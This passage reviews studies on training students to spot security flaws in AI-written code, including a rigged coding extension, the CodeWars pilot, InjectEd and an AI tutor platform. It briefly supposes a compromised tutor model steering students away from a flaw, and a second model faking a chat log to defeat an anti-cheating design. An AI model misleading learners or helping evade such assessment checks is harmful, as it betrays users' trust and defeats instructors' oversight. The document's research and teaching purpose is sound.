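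Rigging a programming tool raises two further problems. Students installed the extension because their instructor gave it to them, which is normally a good reason to trust software. Some may become wary of their instructor, as some employees become wary of the IT department after phishing tests, and a course depends on students trusting the instructor. Students may also reuse the insecure code. A fake phishing email is harmless after the click, but a student who has submitted an insecure encryption function may copy it into another project before receiving the report that explains the exercise. The report therefore has to come quickly and identify the faulty lines, and students need to remove the extension. Park and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board, and their report did identify the lines.

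### When students know they should look for flaws

A more distrustful student isn't necessarily better at telling sound code from flawed code. Chaudhary, Colombo and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that skill in *CodeWars*, a pilot with 32 students at two universities. The students knew that their job was to find flaws, so the study measures how well they find them when they know to look.

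At Cardiff University, 18 students examined three samples of website login code. A student had written the first for a real client. For the second, the researchers gave the same requirements to three AI models and picked DeepSeek's answer as the most complete. That code stored passwords properly but did not require them to be long or complex, and did not lock an account after repeated failed logins. An expert wrote the third as a sound version for comparison. The researchers removed any sign of who had written each one and gave the students no list of flaws.

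Students rated how many security errors each sample contained, from 1 (none) to 5 (many), and guessed whether a person or a model had written it.

| Code sample | Average error rating | Guessed a person | Guessed a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a student | 3.33 | 6 | 6 |
| Written by DeepSeek | 2.43 | 12 | 4 |
| Sound version by an expert | 2.66 | 9 | 10 |

(Not every row adds up to 18, and one student credited the expert's code to both a person and a model.)

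The students rated the sound code as slightly worse than the AI-written code, which did have weaknesses. They reported SQL injection, hard-coded secrets and information leaks in the sound version, none of which were there. These are standard topics in secure-coding courses, and students who expect a flaw may report the ones they know. They might also have assumed that all three samples were flawed because they were part of a security exercise.

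Students mentioned problems with passwords and logins most often, 32 times. They mentioned SQL injection only six times, and some of those mentions concerned the sound code. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that a reader has to connect several parts of a program to recognise SQL injection, while a missing password check is easier to see. The paper doesn't report how many mentions were correct, so readers can't work out what share of the students' warnings were right.

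Students guessed authorship correctly in 19 of 47 attempts, fewer than the half expected by chance. They mostly judged by tidiness, taking errors and inconsistencies as signs of a human author, and neat formatting and generic variable names as signs of a model. This misled them about the expert's tidy code, which more students attributed to a model than to a person, and about DeepSeek's code, which many found untidy.

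Chaudhary and colleagues worry that students may come to trust code because it is neat. The ratings in their study don't support this, since students thought the expert's sample was the tidiest but still rated it worse than DeepSeek's. However, students who have learned to distrust AI-written code, but guess which code that is by its neatness, would scrutinise the wrong files when a teammate's work is mixed with an assistant's. This problem doesn't arise for students using an assistant directly, who already know where the code came from.

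### With and without a list of flaws

At the University of Waikato, 14 students did a guided version. The researchers first taught them the principles of secure development and listed the three kinds of flaws to expect: command injection, buffer overflow, and the format string flaw, in which a printing function treats a user's text as instructions. The students then matched the flaws to five short pieces of code. People had written three of the pieces, and Google's Gemini had written the other two after the researchers asked it for flawed code.

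This table gives the share of students who reported each flaw, and whether the flaw was really there.

| Code | Command injection | Buffer overflow | Format string flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gemini) | 38%, present | 61%, present | 85%, present |
| 2 (Gemini) | 70%, present | 53%, absent | 53%, present |
| 3 (person) | 64%, present | 45%, present | 37%, absent |
| 4 (person) | 35%, absent | 50%, present | 35%, present |
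| 5 (person, badly formatted) | 10%, absent | 60%, present | 10%, absent |

In the second piece of code, as many students reported a buffer overflow, which was absent, as reported the format string flaw, which was present. In the fourth, as many reported command injection, which was absent, as reported the format string flaw, which was again present. Averaged over the whole table, students reported 56% of the flaws that were present and 29% of those that were absent.

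These students distinguished flawed code from sound code only slightly better than chance. If they judged whole files equally well, and 12% of the files had a flaw, as in Schreiber and Tippe's survey of published AI-written code, then among 1,000 files they would correctly flag 67 of the 120 flawed ones and wrongly flag 255 of the 880 sound ones. About one warning in five would be right. The real figure could be quite different, because the sample is only 14 students and judging a whole file is a bigger task than ticking a flaw on a short list.

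Chaudhary and colleagues report that students were 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate on the AI-written code. They measured accuracy as the average share of students who caught each flaw that was present, so a student who ticked every box would score 100%. The first piece of code contained all three flaws, so nobody could raise a false alarm on it. Students' accuracy on the fifth piece, which a person wrote, was within two points of their accuracy on each of Gemini's two pieces. Gemini was also told to include flaws, and these may have been more obvious than the mistakes an assistant makes by accident.

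Comparing the two universities can't show whether the list of three weaknesses helped, because the Cardiff students read larger samples, looked for different kinds of flaws and answered in their own words, so the groups have no common score. The tasks also exercised different skills, since the Waikato students only had to decide whether a listed weakness was present, while the Cardiff students also had to think of the weaknesses themselves, as an auditor must. Even with the list to narrow their search, the Waikato students missed nearly half the flaws.

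Neither group took tests before and after the exercise, so CodeWars shows how students performed but not whether they learned anything. Some students treated the activity as a formal assessment, which may have made them less willing to experiment. The researchers want to make it more engaging by adding scores, time limits and team competitions. Awarding points for correct warnings would encourage students to guess, as the Cardiff students already did, unless they were also penalized for false alarms.

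### Flaws in a student's own project

The Waikato students read code by strangers, whereas an assistant often adds a few lines to a program the student already knows. *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (Frazier and Damevski, 2026) describes InjectEd, a system that produces something similar by using a language model to insert a flaw into a student's finished coursework. The idea is that people learn more from an example connected to something they made themselves.

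Frazier and Damevski studied 71 undergraduates in a software engineering course and a database course. After the students handed in their final projects, the researchers randomly divided them into two groups. One group saw their own code with a flaw added by an AI model. The instructor had checked the model's versions and chosen the most plausible one for each student. The other group saw a textbook-style example of the same type of flaw from Security Injections@Towson. All the students then rated their example on twelve questions, using a scale from 1 to 5.

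Six questions were about learning, such as whether students understood the flaw, felt able to fix it, or felt able to recognise it elsewhere. None showed a statistically significant difference between the groups. The textbook group gave higher ratings for understanding (4.40 against 4.27) and confidence (4.33 against 4.15), although Frazier and Damevski write that students who saw their own code gave consistently higher ratings. Both groups' average ratings were above 4 on most of the learning questions, which left little room for either example to score higher.

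The only significant difference was that students who saw their own code were less confused, averaging 1.93 against 2.37. This could easily be chance, because comparing two groups on twelve unrelated questions will produce at least one significant difference by luck nearly half the time. The paper also reports an effect size of 2.53 on a measure that can't exceed 1, which must be an error.

The students' written comments were more favourable. Several said the example made them think differently about their code, and one wrote that it "showed a type of bug I didn't realize my logic was vulnerable to". Since a model had inserted the flaw, the student's original program may not have been vulnerable. An instructor who uses this method should make clear which mistakes are the student's own.

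This trial has a better design than Bifröst because it assigned students at random and had a comparison group. But the students only looked at a flaw chosen for them and described their own learning, and nobody asked them to find a flaw themselves. An instructor could turn the same material into an audit exercise by returning each project with or without an added flaw and asking the student to decide whether one had been added.

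### Exercises with an AI tutor

Auditors can also ask an AI model for help, and one training platform builds this into its exercises. In *Enabling Secure Coding*, Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues tried it in March 2025 with 18 software developers from industry who had just spent two days at a secure-coding workshop. They classed 11 of the developers as highly experienced.

The platform had three AI-generated challenges, each with a piece of vulnerable code. Developers first marked the flaws without help. They could then chat with a tutor based on GPT-4o mini, which could see the code and their comments but had no answer key. After that, they could revise their comments before repairing the code.

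Making people commit to an answer before they can ask the tutor is a sensible precaution, because otherwise the tutor might do all the searching for them. They still relied on it, though. The researchers kept 28 submissions from 13 people for analysis, and in most of these the chat began with a message such as "Have I found all vulnerabilities?", which the tutor had no way to determine.

Of the 18 developers Amburi and colleagues surveyed, 12 agreed that AI improves the detection of vulnerabilities, and nine chose "trust but verify" as the best description of their attitude. The researchers do not report how many flaws the developers found before and after the chat. That comparison would show what the tutor contributed, and the exercise's steps are well suited to it. The researchers also discarded submissions by people who had mainly used other AI services, so the remaining ones may not represent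 how the whole group worked.

Some courses teach the risks of AI more directly. Nizamani, Chandrashekar and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Thinking Before Prompting*, describe a problem-solving course at Virginia Tech that covers privacy, ethics and secure coding with language models. They asked students to name security concerns about these models at the start and end of the course. The later answers included new topics, such as prompt injection and invented information. These answers show that students knew more about the risks, but not whether they could find a flaw in an assistant's code. Awareness alone can be of little use, as the Bifröst students who distrusted such code show.

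### A module that nobody has tested yet

In *Beyond AI Delegation*, Haindl, Eigner and Kieseberg (2026) propose a more demanding course, a master's module called Advanced Secure Coding. They are concerned that students who let an AI model do the work skip the effort that produces understanding, so the module prescribes how students must prompt the model to control what it does.

Students would work on a web application with a planted SQL injection flaw in its login page. In the first activity, they would tell the model to ask them questions, one at a time, until they found the flaw themselves. In the second, the model would compare three repairs, and students would choose one and defend their choice in writing. The repairs would be a placeholder like the one for `find_user`, a library that builds queries, and a custom function that cleans the input. In the third, students would rewrite the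 code while the model explained the security reason for each step.

The marks would depend on the chat log, the written defence, the repaired code, and a description of the change that a colleague or an auditor could act on. Students would therefore practise explaining a flaw as well as finding it. Haindl and colleagues also believe that the design resists cheating, because a student who handed the whole project to an AI model would produce a chat log with no sign of reasoning. That seems optimistic, since a student could have a second model write the student's side of the conversation, and agents already solve capture-the-flag puzzles on their own.

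One of the module's aims is to teach students to recognise when an AI suggestion introduces a new risk, but none of the three proposed activities deliberately gives them an insecure suggestion. Students know that the application contains a planted flaw, and the model guides them. If the model were compromised, it could ask about other parts of the code instead. Combining this module with an exercise like Bifröst would give students a reason to question the model as well as the application.

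The module has not yet been taught, so there are no data on how students perform in it. Haindl and colleagues have used their prompting methods in another master's course, on research methods, where students wrote thesis proposals, but they took no controlled measurements. They plan to teach the secure-coding module in the following academic year and test students' security reasoning before and after it.
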